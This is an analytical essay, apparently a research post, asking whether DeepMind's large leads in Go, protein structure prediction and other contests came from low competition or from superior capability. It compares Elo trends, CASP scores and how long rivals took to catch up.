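Go programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and by 2012 they were at 4 or 5 dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger by DeepMind's ratings, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to extra computing power during play. So the first AlphaGo was roughly on trend. The surprise was DeepMind's best later system, which by his count was about eight stones stronger again and seven to ten stones ahead of trend. He credited about three of the stones ahead of trend to computing power. He called this perhaps six years ahead of schedule, and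 accepted that DeepMind was about five years ahead of its nearest competition.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in handicap stones. He asked what a graph of chess progress would look like if it were measured in pawn handicaps, and suspected that choosing a measure in hindsight could make any result look predictable. He said Elo was the obvious choice, and that the gaps between professional ranks might be compressed in stones but not in Elo. He would not have been shocked to learn that a perfect player couldn't beat Lee Sedol after giving him nine stones, so he found eight stones of progress beyond AlphaGo implausible. He also doubted that the earlier programs had been as strong as 5 dan, except perhaps under narrow conditions such as fast games.

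DeepMind's data support part of this objection. In the 2016 tournament, a four-stone handicap was worth about 600 Elo points to Crazy Stone, 525 to Zen and 460 to the weaker Pachi. A handicap stone therefore has no fixed Elo value and seems to matter more between stronger players. Christiano replied that he had only used "stone" as a name for the Elo gap between neighbouring amateur ranks, which DeepMind put at 230 points. He also said his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, so nobody could have chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary.

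When he redid the sum in Elo, the lead came out larger:

- Before DeepMind, the best programs gained about 200 points a year.
- DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the 2012 level, which is 16 years of progress.
- About five years had passed since 2012, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule.
- At least two of those years came from better hardware during play, and ratings from self-play tend to exaggerate gaps at the top.

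This brought his estimate to seven to nine years, and in a later edit he gave ten as his best guess. He accepted that this was a lot more than five.

Christiano wrote "AlphaZero", the name of a later DeepMind program that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, but the ratings he linked to come from the paper on AlphaGo Zero. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, rates AlphaGo Zero at 5,185, AlphaGo Master at 4,858, the version that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739, and the version that beat Fan Hui at 3,144. Master was similar to Zero but also used human games and features, and it won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

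Christiano's figure of 3,200 points seems to start from the wrong year. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is 3,256 points above Crazy Stone's 1,929, but Crazy Stone's rating is for its 2015 version, released only about two years before AlphaGo Zero. At 200 points a year, AlphaGo Zero was therefore 14 years ahead of the trend, before any deduction for hardware. The lead is larger if the trend had already slowed. Crazy Stone took just over two years to climb from 5 to 6 dan, which is closer to 100 points a year, and at that pace AlphaGo Zero was nearly 30 years ahead. Christiano's estimate of ten years therefore depends heavily on which past period is used to set the trend.

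Self-play ratings are less of a problem for the top two programs. The 327-point gap between Zero and Master implies that Zero should win about 87% of their games, and it won 89 of 100. But both programs came from the same laboratory and shared a design. No outside program was strong enough to test the upper end of the scale, where 1,446 points separate Zero from the version that beat Lee.

Being ten years ahead of trend also doesn't mean that rivals would need ten years to catch up. The trend shows how fast Go programs improved when few people worked on them, with little computing power. A rival with DeepMind's budget would have no reason to move that slowly.

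### Chess as a comparison

Chess had attracted far more effort than Go. IBM built Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Brundage judged AlphaGo's team to be similar in scale to Deep Blue's. Using ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, AI Impacts found no jump in chess equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Yudkowsky had guessed that chess progress would rise a little with Deep Blue, level off, and then jump with DeepMind's programs. But DeepMind never released AlphaZero for outsiders to test, so the Swedish ratings can't show whether it was a jump.

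AlphaZero still allows a fairly direct comparison between Go and chess, because DeepMind used nearly the same method for both. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, winning 28 and drawing 72, a margin of about 100 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's margin over the Go program Crazy Stone was more than 30 times as large. This is the pattern to expect if the amount of earlier work matters, since many people had worked on chess programs and few on Go programs.

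The games also differ in ways unrelated to effort. Strong chess players draw often, which keeps rating gaps small near the top. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, and programmers could write usable rules for judging a chess position long before they could for Go. Chess may have rewarded steady engineering while Go needed one missing technique. In that case, progress in Go would have come in larger jumps than in chess even with equal funding.

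### Stratego, Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces from the other. Hidden information makes self-play harder. Two copies of a program can cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, each learning to beat the other's latest strategy without becoming a better player overall. In 2022 DeepMind published a strong Stratego program called DeepNash, which still fell short of the best humans. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that earlier industrial work on the game took several years, dozens of researchers and millions of dollars of computing.

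Their own program, Ataraxos, cost a few thousand dollars to train. The six researchers, from four American universities, stopped the circling by starting two settings high and lowering them together during training. One penalises the program for committing too heavily to a single strategy, and the other controls how much each round of training can change it. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, who has won more Stratego titles than anyone else, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. At the 2025 world championship it won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

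Ataraxos and DeepNash did not play each other, so the evidence that Ataraxos is stronger comes from their results against people. By that evidence, DeepMind's lead lasted under three years, and Ataraxos ended it at a small fraction of the cost. This fits a neglected field, where the leader's result can be good but far from the best that a determined group could achieve. But the training cost excludes years of research, since Sokota and others had published the underlying methods in 2023 and 2024. The same result can also support Yudkowsky, because a small team with a better idea overtook a much richer one.

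The amount of competition is harder to judge in two popular video games. In 2019 OpenAI Five, built by OpenAI, beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in StarCraft II. The Chinese technology company Tencent also built StarCraft II programs, so DeepMind had at least one well-funded rival there. It is unclear how many people and how much computing power each company committed, so neither game is a good test of whether a lead came from a lack of rivals.

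### Yudkowsky's counterexample: EfficientZero

In November 2021 Yudkowsky gave an example that he thought nearly refuted Christiano's view. EfficientZero, a new program, had learned to play old Atari video games from about two hours of play each. Its average score on this benchmark was 2.7 times the previous best, and its median score 2.8 times. The advance was in sample efficiency, meaning how much experience a program needs to reach a given level. DeepMind had put a lot of work into Atari games, including with MuZero, a program that learns how a game behaves and then plans ahead. Yudkowsky considered this line of research one of the closest to general AI, so he thought Christiano's view ruled out a big jump there.

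The writer Gwern Branwen thought the scores were the wrong measure and asked how much more experience the earlier programs would have needed to catch up. He guessed that the most efficient version of MuZero would have needed about four times as much.

Christiano accepted that guess for the sake of argument and asked how hard anyone had been trying. MuZero had not been optimised for learning from so little play. It did not hold the record on this task when DeepMind published it, and by late 2020 a much smaller academic group held the record with a method called SPR. SPR learned from each frame by predicting how the program's whole internal representation of the game would change, whereas MuZero mainly predicted rewards. EfficientZero combined SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's look-ahead search. Christiano thought that most academics would have expected the combination to work well, and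 that few had tried it because MuZero was hard to rebuild. If results on the task had improved about fourfold one year and twofold the next, another fourfold gain was not shocking.

Like the LessWrong commenter, Yudkowsky suspected that this answer could excuse any jump after the fact. Christiano replied that his view gave probabilities that depended on how fast a field had been moving, how many people were working on it and how directly they were aiming at that measure. He said that if DeepMind had spent at least as much effort on this exact task after MuZero and failed, he would have put the chance of a similar-sized project making big progress at only 10 to 20%.

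Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, argued that if DeepMind believed Atari and sample efficiency mattered for general AI, and still left an easy gain for others, then people working directly towards general AI don't reliably make the intermediate advances. Christiano answered that Atari had become a small part of DeepMind's work and that learning these games in two hours had almost no economic value. He estimated that the task was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

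He also accepted that his view holds only if the research leading to such AI is mainstream and gets more work than language models did in 2021. EfficientZero doesn't contradict that, since hardly anyone was competing on its benchmark. But it shows that a leading laboratory can leave a gap in a subject it cares about, and that outsiders can find the gap first.

### How long rivals took to match AlphaGo

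Few rivals caught up quickly after the first AlphaGo paper appeared in January 2016. Attempts to copy AlphaGo made no progress until late 2017, mainly because it had learned from a large set of expert games that others found hard to obtain, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). Facebook's program went offline after AlphaGo's victory. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a handicap, while the rival program Zen beat the veteran professional Kobayashi Koichi with a three-stone head start.

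AlphaGo Zero removed the obstacle in October 2017 because it needed no human games. Several groups then rebuilt it, and *Learning to Play* (2026) describes three of the results. Facebook wrote ELF OpenGo, Tencent released PhoenixGo with a trained network that anyone could use, and volunteers pooled computing power to train Leela Zero. PhoenixGo won a world competition for Go programs in 2018. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that ELF OpenGo, released in May 2018, won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30.

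DeepMind's lead in beating top professionals lasted about two years and two months, counting from AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol to the release of ELF OpenGo. It may have been shorter, since Tencent's program Fine Art was already winning computer tournaments in 2017. Rivals took about seven months after the publication of AlphaGo Zero's method to build superhuman programs of their own. Nobody can date when a rival matched AlphaGo Zero itself, because it never played an outside program of similar strength.

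The cost of catching up also fell quickly. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, listed the computing power behind each program's main training run:

| Program | Developer | Computing power for training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | DeepMind | about 41 years on one TPU, Google's specialised AI chip |
| ELF OpenGo | Facebook | about 74 years on one GPU |
| KataGo | David Wu, at the trading firm Jane Street | about 1.4 years on one GPU |

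KataGo passed ELF OpenGo's final strength after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. One of Wu's changes was to search most moves quickly and only a few deeply. The program could then finish more games to train the value network on, while the deep searches still gave the policy network good examples. Wu also trained the network to predict who would end up owning each point on the board, as well as who would win. If a player loses because of a mistake in one corner, the result alone reveals little about where the mistake was, but a map of the final territory shows which corner the network misjudged. Wu's roughly 50-fold improvement on DeepMind's method suggests that DeepMind had left much undone when it took the lead.

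### How much of the lead was low competition?

Low competition explains the first AlphaGo's lead well. Experts had said that more effort would help, but the largest company in the contest assigned only one or two people to it. DeepMind used a team about ten times that size and needed only a modest number of chips. The comparison with chess also supports this explanation, but more weakly because the games differ.

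A lack of competitors explains less well what DeepMind did next. In the 19 months between the match with Lee Sedol and the AlphaGo Zero paper, the rating of DeepMind's best program rose by 1,446 points, equal to about seven years of progress at the old rate. Faster hardware during play can't explain the gain, because AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs and the version that beat Lee used 48. By then, everyone interested in Go knew that deep learning worked, and Tencent was putting money into the game. Rivals may still have had too little reason to match DeepMind's spending on a board game, but DeepMind's researchers may also have been unusually good at finding the next idea.

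The fast copying after October 2017 doesn't show which of these possibilities is right, because Facebook, Tencent and Wu all started from DeepMind's published design. No well-funded rival had spent years on Go before DeepMind published its method.

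## Why did AlphaFold beat dozens of established research groups?

DeepMind faced rivals in protein structure prediction that it had not faced in Go. AlQuraishi, whose own program competed against AlphaFold in 2018, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that "This is not Go". DeepMind's team had about ten researchers, most of them specialists in machine learning rather than proteins. Its success shows that large leads can arise even where many people compete.

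### How far ahead AlphaFold was

AlQuraishi measured progress by the best team's average GDT score on the hardest proteins, those with folds unlike any known structure. Between 2016 and 2018, that score rose about 1.8 times as much as in an average two-year cycle since 2012. In AI Impacts' terms, DeepMind made 3.6 years of progress in two years. The second-placed Zhang group improved by almost exactly as much as in an average cycle, so the rest of the field was on trend. AlQuraishi warned against relying much on this baseline because it covers only three contests and follows about ten years of almost no progress. Academic groups had also gained about as many points between 2014 and 2016 as DeepMind added in the next two years.

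AlphaFold's lead was several times larger in 2020 than in 2018. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, put the margin on the hardest proteins at about six points in 2018 and 25 in 2020, according to MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology*. Those figures come from the winning team, but CASP's rankings also show a much larger lead in 2020. The assessors calculate how many standard deviations each prediction lies above the average entry for that protein, then add up these z-scores over all the proteins. The totals below come from two reviews, *Before and after AlphaFold2* for 2018 and *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* for 2020. The last row comes from AlQuraishi's post *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020).

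| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold's margin in GDT, hardest proteins | about 6 points | 25 points |
| CASP ranking total, AlphaFold | 52.8 | 244.0 |
| CASP ranking total, second team | 36.6 | 92.1 |
| Proteins on which AlphaFold came first | about a third | 88 of 97 |

The 2018 totals cover only the hardest proteins, so they can't be compared directly with the 2020 totals. The ratio of the first-place total to the second-place total is more useful, and it rose from 1.4 in 2018 to 2.6 in 2020. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold's 2020 total was two to three times those of the next groups for every class of protein.

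Other measures support Jumper's figure of 25 points. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review that evaluated several systems on the 2020 proteins, used the TM-score, a measure of overall similarity that runs from 0 to 1. On the 23 hardest proteins, AlphaFold averaged 0.84 and the second-placed group, led by David Baker at the University of Washington, averaged 0.61. On all 87 proteins, AlphaFold averaged 0.91 and three of the strongest other entries averaged 0.74, 0.71 and 0.70. AlphaFold's lead over the best of these three was about four times the gap between the best and worst of them. AlphaFold therefore doesn't look like the luckiest of many similar teams, and it also won twice. If a hundred equally able teams had entered each contest, a particular newcomer would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning both.

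AlphaFold's margin can also be expressed in years of progress. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) gives the best median score on the hardest proteins as about 40 in 2016, 58.9 in 2018 and 87 in 2020. A random guess scores about 20, a roughly correct overall shape about 50, and a prediction with nearly every detail right above 90. If the 19-point rise from 2016 to 2018 was 1.8 times the usual, the usual pace was about five points a year. At that pace, the six-point margin equaled a little over a year of the field's progress, and the 25-point margin nearly five years.

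The jump looks bigger when measured against AlQuraishi's forecast. After the 2018 contest, he expected scores above 90 on most proteins to take about ten more years, and DeepMind got there in two. The other teams had not fallen behind, since he reckoned that the second-best team in 2020 was about where he had expected the best to be in 2022.

The result was so good that one assessor, Nick Grishin, told a meeting in August 2020 that the unnamed "group 427" was either close to solving the problem or had cheated, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. The group could not have copied the structure of one test protein, because the laboratory that supplied it had X-ray data but had not managed to turn them into a structure. Group 427's model scored about 80 on that protein, and the next best about 55. Andrei Lupas, an assessor whose laboratory had spent a decade on such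 a protein, told Scientific American that the group's model gave him the structure in half an hour.

### How the 2018 system worked

AlphaFold and its main rivals all relied on evolutionary data. Related species carry versions of the same protein that differ in sequence but fold into nearly the same shape. If mutations at two positions tend to appear together, the positions are probably close in space, because a change in one has to fit a change in the other. Researchers find such pairs by lining up the related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment.

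DeepMind changed both steps of the method that most groups used until about 2018. Those groups used neural networks to predict whether the two amino acids in each pair were within 8 ångströms of each other. They then gave these contacts to a complicated folding program, which searched for a shape that fitted them.

1. Its network predicted how likely each possible distance was for each pair, instead of a yes or no.
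2. The team converted these probabilities into an energy, which is low when a pair sits at a likely distance and high when it sits at an unlikely one.
3. A standard optimisation method moved the whole chain, a little at a time, in whatever direction lowered the total energy.

In simplified form, the energy is

*E* = −Σ ln(*P*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*d*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / *Q*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*d*<sub>*ij*</sub>)),

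where the sum runs over all pairs *i* and *j*, *d*<sub>*ij*</sub> is their distance in the current shape, *P* is the network's probability for that distance, and *Q* is the probability one would expect without knowing the sequence. Suppose the network gives a pair a 60% chance of being about 6 ångströms apart, where 10% would be normal. Placing them there contributes −ln 6, or about −1.8. If 12 ångströms has a 10% chance where 30% would be normal, placing them there contributes about +1.1, so the optimiser pulls them closer together. Where the network is unsure, the energy hardly changes with distance and the pair exerts little pull. A yes-or-no contact can't express that difference.

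AlQuraishi thought dividing by *Q*, which he called the reference state, made a surprisingly large difference. The AlphaFold team also added a conventional physics-based energy. They had started with a much more complex folding procedure that assembled the protein from fragments, but found halfway through the contest that simple minimisation worked just as well.

AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from these ideas and half from the engineering of the distance-predicting network, which had 220 blocks of layers and 21 million parameters. According to *Deep learning methods in protein structure prediction*, the network's developers credited its accuracy to depth, the size of the protein fragments it processed, a training set of about 29,000 proteins, modern training techniques, and the detail in the predicted distances. Only the last of these is among the ideas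 AlQuraishi meant. He also doubted the team would have found the simple method if it had not been able to try and discard complicated ones so quickly, which makes the two halves hard to separate.

### A contest every two years

AlQuraishi's first explanation for the academics' defeat was that research groups kept their findings from one another until CASP announced its results, so new ideas spread through the field once every two years. Machine learning groups typically shared their findings within months.

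A simple calculation shows how much progress can be lost when groups work separately between contests. Suppose 20 ideas would each improve predictions equally, and each group finds four of them at random. Any one group misses a given idea 80% of the time, and all ten groups miss it 11% of the time. Together, ten groups know about 18 of the 20 ideas, but each group's system contains only four, so a rival with five would have the best system.

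In 2018, a few weeks before the results came out, Jinbo Xu of the University of Chicago published a method that predicted distances instead of contacts, and some competitors expected him to win. But Xu kept only the most likely distance for each pair of amino acids and used a fairly simple folding program. The Zhang group still predicted contacts but had one of the best folding programs. AlQuraishi thought the two groups together knew enough to build a system that might have rivalled AlphaFold.

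He was less confident elsewhere in the same post, calling the idea highly speculative and guessing that combining the two approaches would gain about half a cycle of progress. AlphaFold was about 0.8 of a cycle ahead of the Zhang group, so even on this lower guess, combining the approaches would have removed more than half of the lead.

Secrecy explains much less of DeepMind's win in 2020. DeepMind had described its method in two talks at the 2018 conference, in enough detail for many groups to reproduce the results right away. About half the teams in 2020 mentioned deep learning in their summaries. Baker told MIT Technology Review that his group's new system, trRosetta, used some of DeepMind's 2018 ideas and still came a "very distant second". DeepMind's margin on the hardest proteins grew about fourfold even though its rivals had learned from its first system.

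### Engineers, chips and data

Academic laboratories employ almost no research engineers, because they can't match what companies pay. Students and postdoctoral researchers do most of the work, and they leave after a few years. AlQuraishi thought much of AlphaFold's success in 2018 probably came from training models at large scale, which he described as mainly a software engineering problem.

Hardware alone doesn't seem to explain AlphaFold's lead. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that initial training of the 2020 model took about a week on 128 cores of Google's TPU chips, and fine-tuning took another four days. This was a lot of computing for a university group, but within reach of a drug company or a rival technology company. As with AlphaGo, the figure leaves out failed experiments, which may have used far more computing.

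AlphaFold also used far more computing power than it needed to make its contest predictions. AlQuraishi was baffled to hear that a single prediction could occupy 5 to 40 GPUs for hours or days. This was partly because DeepMind ran the network several times on different samples of the related sequences and combined the results. Jumper and colleagues later found that skipping this step made predictions eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

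DeepMind had no great advantage in data either. The network learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental structures. DeepMind also helped build a new database of about 2.2 billion protein sequences, but it released the database publicly and several other CASP teams used it. When Jumper and colleagues repeated their 2020 predictions without it, the average score fell by only 0.4 GDT points. Removing a different public database instead lowered the score by 0.7 points. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points, about a quarter of AlphaFold's margin over the second-placed team.

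### Why drug companies stayed out

Drug companies routinely use protein structures, and some hold private collections of experimental structures that rival the public archive for certain protein families. AlQuraishi was angry that companies such as Novartis and Pfizer had spent almost nothing on methods for predicting structures and let an outsider beat everyone on a problem that mattered more to them than to Google. He compared this to a drug company winning an image-recognition contest that technology companies had ignored.

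In his second post, he gives a reason for their absence. Most of the cost of a new drug comes after researchers have found its target and designed a molecule to fit it. Designing a small-molecule drug also often requires accuracy finer than an ångström and the shape of the protein with the drug attached, whereas AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins on their own. He therefore expected that even this much better system would probably not change drug discovery in the short term. He still thought the companies should have invested, mainly to build research groups that would attract good machine learning researchers.

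In the entry model, the prize was small even for the companies that cared most about proteins, and smaller still if they expected academics to publish a solution they could use. Solving protein structure prediction therefore mattered to science but, like mastering Go, would earn little money. AlphaFold's many rivals were mostly university groups, which compete for publications and grants.

This began to change before the 2020 contest, when Microsoft and Tencent entered. Neither came close to AlphaFold, although it is unclear how many people either company assigned to the problem.

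### New ideas, and whether 2020 was different in kind

AlQuraishi considered the 2018 result an unusually fast version of ordinary academic progress. He thought the 2020 result was different, and compared it to a computer vision team reaching 2020's accuracy in 2012. DeepMind had first tried to extend its 2018 system. When that stopped working, Jumper told Scientific American, the team developed a new network that included more information about the physics and geometry of proteins and predicted the final structure directly.

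Bouatta and colleagues attribute the new system's success to four features:

- **Raw sequences.** Earlier systems boiled the alignment of related sequences down to statistics about pairs of positions. AlphaFold 2 works on the sequences themselves, so it can use patterns that involve more than two positions.
- **Attention.** This technique, which language models also use, lets the network learn which parts of its input matter to which others. Two amino acids far apart on the chain can influence each other as easily as two neighbours.
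- **Symmetry.** Part of the network works directly on three-dimensional positions, and is built so that turning or moving the whole protein turns or moves the answer in the same way. The network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately.
- **End-to-end training.** The error in the final structure adjusts nearly every part of the system. In 2018 the network had only learned to predict distances, and a separate step made the structure.

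AlphaFold 2 also uses geometry when it updates its information about pairs of amino acids. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The network repeatedly revises its information about each pair using the other two sides of such triangles, which pushes its predictions towards distances that can all exist in one shape.

Most of these ideas had precedents outside DeepMind. AlQuraishi and another group had each built end-to-end systems by 2018, but these used less information about related sequences and could not compete on accuracy. Other researchers had been developing networks with the same kind of symmetry since about 2018. AlQuraishi's laboratory had spent two years on a similar approach to refining structures in three dimensions, but the computing requirements slowed it down and DeepMind got there first.

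DeepMind's own tests suggest that no single idea accounts for the lead. In an ablation study, Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system and retrained it to see how much worse it got, and found that many mechanisms contributed to its accuracy. The network produced very accurate structures with either of its two kinds of triangle update, but did better with both. Training on known structures alone gave high accuracy, and adding the system's own most confident predictions for other proteins improved it considerably. *Starting at Go* interprets the study as showing that the separate contributions largely add up to the whole.

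An ablation study measures how much a finished system loses without a part, but gives little evidence of how hard that part was to find. Even so, the results suggest that AlphaFold 2 depended more on many separate advances than on one insight, which makes luck a less likely reason for the long lead. AlQuraishi had expected the field to need ten years for what DeepMind did in two.

He attributed this speed first to the people on the team, and said a different group within DeepMind would probably have had a different outcome. Resources helped, but he gave more weight to organisation. DeepMind's researchers had few administrative duties, had years of experience, and worked towards one shared goal, an approach he called "fast and focused". Eighteen of them shared first authorship on the team's contest summary. This would be very unusual at a university, where careers depend on individual credit.

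### Does effective effort rescue the low-competition explanation?

In 2018, academics outnumbered DeepMind's team by at least ten to one, but each academic system was largely the work of one laboratory. Contest results depend on the effort that goes into a single system before the deadline. By that standard, DeepMind's team of ten may have been the largest entrant, so its large lead is compatible with the low-competition explanation.

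But effective effort also includes talent and coordination, so the low-competition explanation would fit any lead. Whoever wins by a wide margin must have had more of something, and one can always say afterwards that the rivals' effective effort was low. The explanation would then be the same as the capability explanation, since "the others put in too little" and "the winner was much better" would describe the same facts.

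It becomes testable again if we count only the things another organisation could have bought or decided to do:

- how many people work full-time on one system
- how many of them are research engineers
- how much computing power they have
- how often they share results with others working on the problem

An observer could have collected all of this in 2017 without knowing who would win. If the low-competition explanation is right, a second organisation with similar inputs would have finished close behind AlphaFold, whereas under the capability explanation it would still have finished far behind.

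By this test, the 2018 result fits the low-competition explanation well. No rival had DeepMind's combination of staff, engineers and chips. Other groups already had, between them, much of the knowledge needed to match its system, and DeepMind led by only a year or two of progress.

The 2020 result is harder to explain this way. By then everyone knew that deep learning was working on the problem, DeepMind had explained its first method, and two large technology companies had entered. If the first lead had come from neglect, the second should have been smaller. It may be that two years was too short for universities to change how they hire and share, that drug companies were still absent, and that Microsoft and Tencent made only small attempts. In that case, nobody with comparable inputs really tried. But those inputs don't explain why DeepMind abandoned an approach that had just won and found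 a much better one within two years. At least part of the 2020 lead probably came from unusually good people and judgement.

### How long rivals took to catch up

AlphaFold's 2018 lead lasted about a year, roughly what the six-point margin would suggest. Baker's group and its collaborators released trRosetta, which closely resembled the first AlphaFold, about halfway between the two contests.

AlphaFold 2 is a more informative case, because DeepMind at first revealed little about how it worked. AlQuraishi complained that its talk at the 2020 conference was "almost entirely devoid of detail". Rivals still learned a lot from it, including that near-experimental accuracy was possible and that the system used attention, raw sequences and end-to-end training. In June 2021, less than seven months after the contest results, Baker's group released RoseTTAFold, which used similar ideas and came close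 to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. DeepMind published its full method and code a month later. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (AlQuraishi, 2021) says DeepMind had planned this well before RoseTTAFold appeared.

RoseTTAFold is evidence against DeepMind having had a very large capability advantage. In well under a year, a university group working from an outline of the winning method closed most of a gap equal to nearly five years of ordinary progress. But this doesn't show that the group would have found the method without the outline, and the design that had earned it second place was based on DeepMind's previous ideas.

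Nobody knows exactly when an independent rival would have fully matched AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind released its code, which removed most of the reason to try. In 2022 OpenFold, a project AlQuraishi helped lead, retrained the system from scratch and reached about the same accuracy, but it worked from DeepMind's published design. CASP scores also can no longer separate the best systems on single proteins. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues compared the best predictions from the three contests up to 2024 and found no rise in the share within 1 ångström of the experimental structure, which suggests that predictions had reached the limit of what experiments can check.

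AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. The paper described the method, but DeepMind released the code only in November, for non-commercial use. Rivals already had a strong commercial reason to build their own versions. Chai Discovery, a drug-discovery start-up, released Chai-1 in September, and a group at MIT released Boltz-1 in November. Both developers reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's. Measured from publication to Chai-1's release, DeepMind's lead was about four months, although it had the system for some time before publication.

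Isomorphic Labs has not published the method behind its 2026 drug-design system. Outsiders can compare their own models with the accuracy figures the company chose to release, but they can't run the system on new proteins. A rival may already have matched it or may be years behind. A blind contest that both entered would be the clearest way to find out.

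## Do we see mostly the contests that leading labs chose and won?

DeepMind chose to work on both Go and protein structure, and both became famous because it won. Either fact could make large leads look more common than they are. Laboratories enter areas where they expect to do well, and people later remember the big wins and forget the rest. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a laboratory that picked its problems at random would still look dominant if people remembered only its best results.

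### How the labs pick their problems

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and leads it, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), he listed three features of a problem that suits AI:

- an enormous number of possible solutions to search through
- a clear measure of success
- plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both

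DeepMind's two famous problems, Go and protein structure prediction, both fit this description. A Go board has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, the rules determine the winner, and a program can play as many games against itself as its computing power allows. A typical protein could take an estimated 10<sup>300</sup> shapes, CASP's scores measure success, and experimenters had already worked out about 170,000 structures.

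None of Hassabis's criteria concerns rivals. Chess meets them as well as Go does, although far more people had worked on chess, so a lab that followed them would not always end up alone. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, gave a similar test in Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind’s Pushmeet Kohli on AI’s Scientific Revolution*. He said that AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for new algorithms, can work on any problem where people trust the method of checking the answers.

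According to Decoding Bio, a newsletter that interviewed Kohli, DeepMind looks for problems that a field agrees are transformative but believes are decades away, and bets on solving them in a third of the time. Few companies will fund a large team for something their own experts expect to take another 30 years, so DeepMind may face little serious competition whether or not it considers rivals when choosing problems. Choosing such problems also makes any success look early. If experts expect 30 years and DeepMind needs ten, the result comes 20 years ahead of the forecasts, even if another team is only months behind.

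OpenAI chose Dota 2 largely for practical reasons. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described the choice in Y Combinator's *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017). In late 2016 his team wanted a hard game in which success would be "binary testable", and they went down the list of the most popular games on the game-streaming site Twitch. League of Legends came first, but it didn't run on Linux and had no interface that let a program play. Dota 2 was the first game on the list with all the right properties. By coincidence, its developer, Valve, released an interface for bots a few weeks later.

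Winning at games also brought prestige. Tony Peng's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (Synced, 2018) described beating humans as a convincing way for AI researchers to make their mark, as DeepMind had done at Go. OpenAI (2018) gave a scientific reason for choosing complex video games, saying they come closer to the messiness of the real world than chess or Go.

OpenAI chose Dota 2 without knowing that its methods would work. Irpan (2017), in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, argued that the best research games force people to invent new techniques, and thought that nobody could solve Dota 2 with the methods of the time. OpenAI's researchers had expected much the same, but then found that an existing learning algorithm made a lot of progress when they ran it on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores.

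Both laboratories required a clear score and something to learn from before they entered a contest. Prestige or popularity then helped them choose among the problems that qualified. Neither Hassabis nor Brockman cited a lack of rivals as a reason. But both were speaking after they had won, and a company has little to gain from saying that it chose a contest because nobody else had entered.

How much a laboratory can lengthen its leads by choosing well depends on its foresight. Suppose it would lead by 12 months on average on a random problem, with individual leads following an exponential distribution. If it could tell in advance which of ten problems would give the longest lead, its average lead on that one would be

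12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 35 months.

With no foresight, the average stays at 12. Brockman's account suggests that OpenAI had little foresight. Before its 2017 match against a leading professional, the team put its chances at about 50/50, and its nightly estimates had swung between certain defeat and certain victory. This is only a rough guide, because predicting that rivals are weak may be easier than predicting a win over a human champion.

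### Projects that earned no lasting lead

Hassabis ended his lecture with six other DeepMind projects: spotting eye disease in retinal scans, judging the effects of genetic mutations, controlling the plasma in fusion reactors, multiplying matrices faster, finding new materials, and forecasting the weather. People debating runaway leads have mostly ignored these projects, at least two of which produced no meaningful time lead.

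Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, and mathematicians look for ways to do it with fewer multiplications of individual numbers. In October 2022 DeepMind reported that its program AlphaTensor had found a way to multiply two 5-by-5 matrices, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, with 96 multiplications, two fewer than the previous record. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, researchers in Austria, responded with a method that needs 95.

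In weather forecasting, Huawei posted its model, Pangu-Weather, in November 2022, and DeepMind posted GraphCast the following month. DeepMind reported more accurate forecasts than Huawei's, but Huawei had already published a strong system.

Adding these to the leads described in earlier sections gives a rough list for one laboratory.

| DeepMind result | Year | Time until a rival came close or did better |
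|---|---|---|
| Go, beating top professionals | 2016 | about 26 months |
| AlphaFold, first version | 2018 | about a year |
| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | under 7 months |
| Stratego | 2022 | under 3 years |
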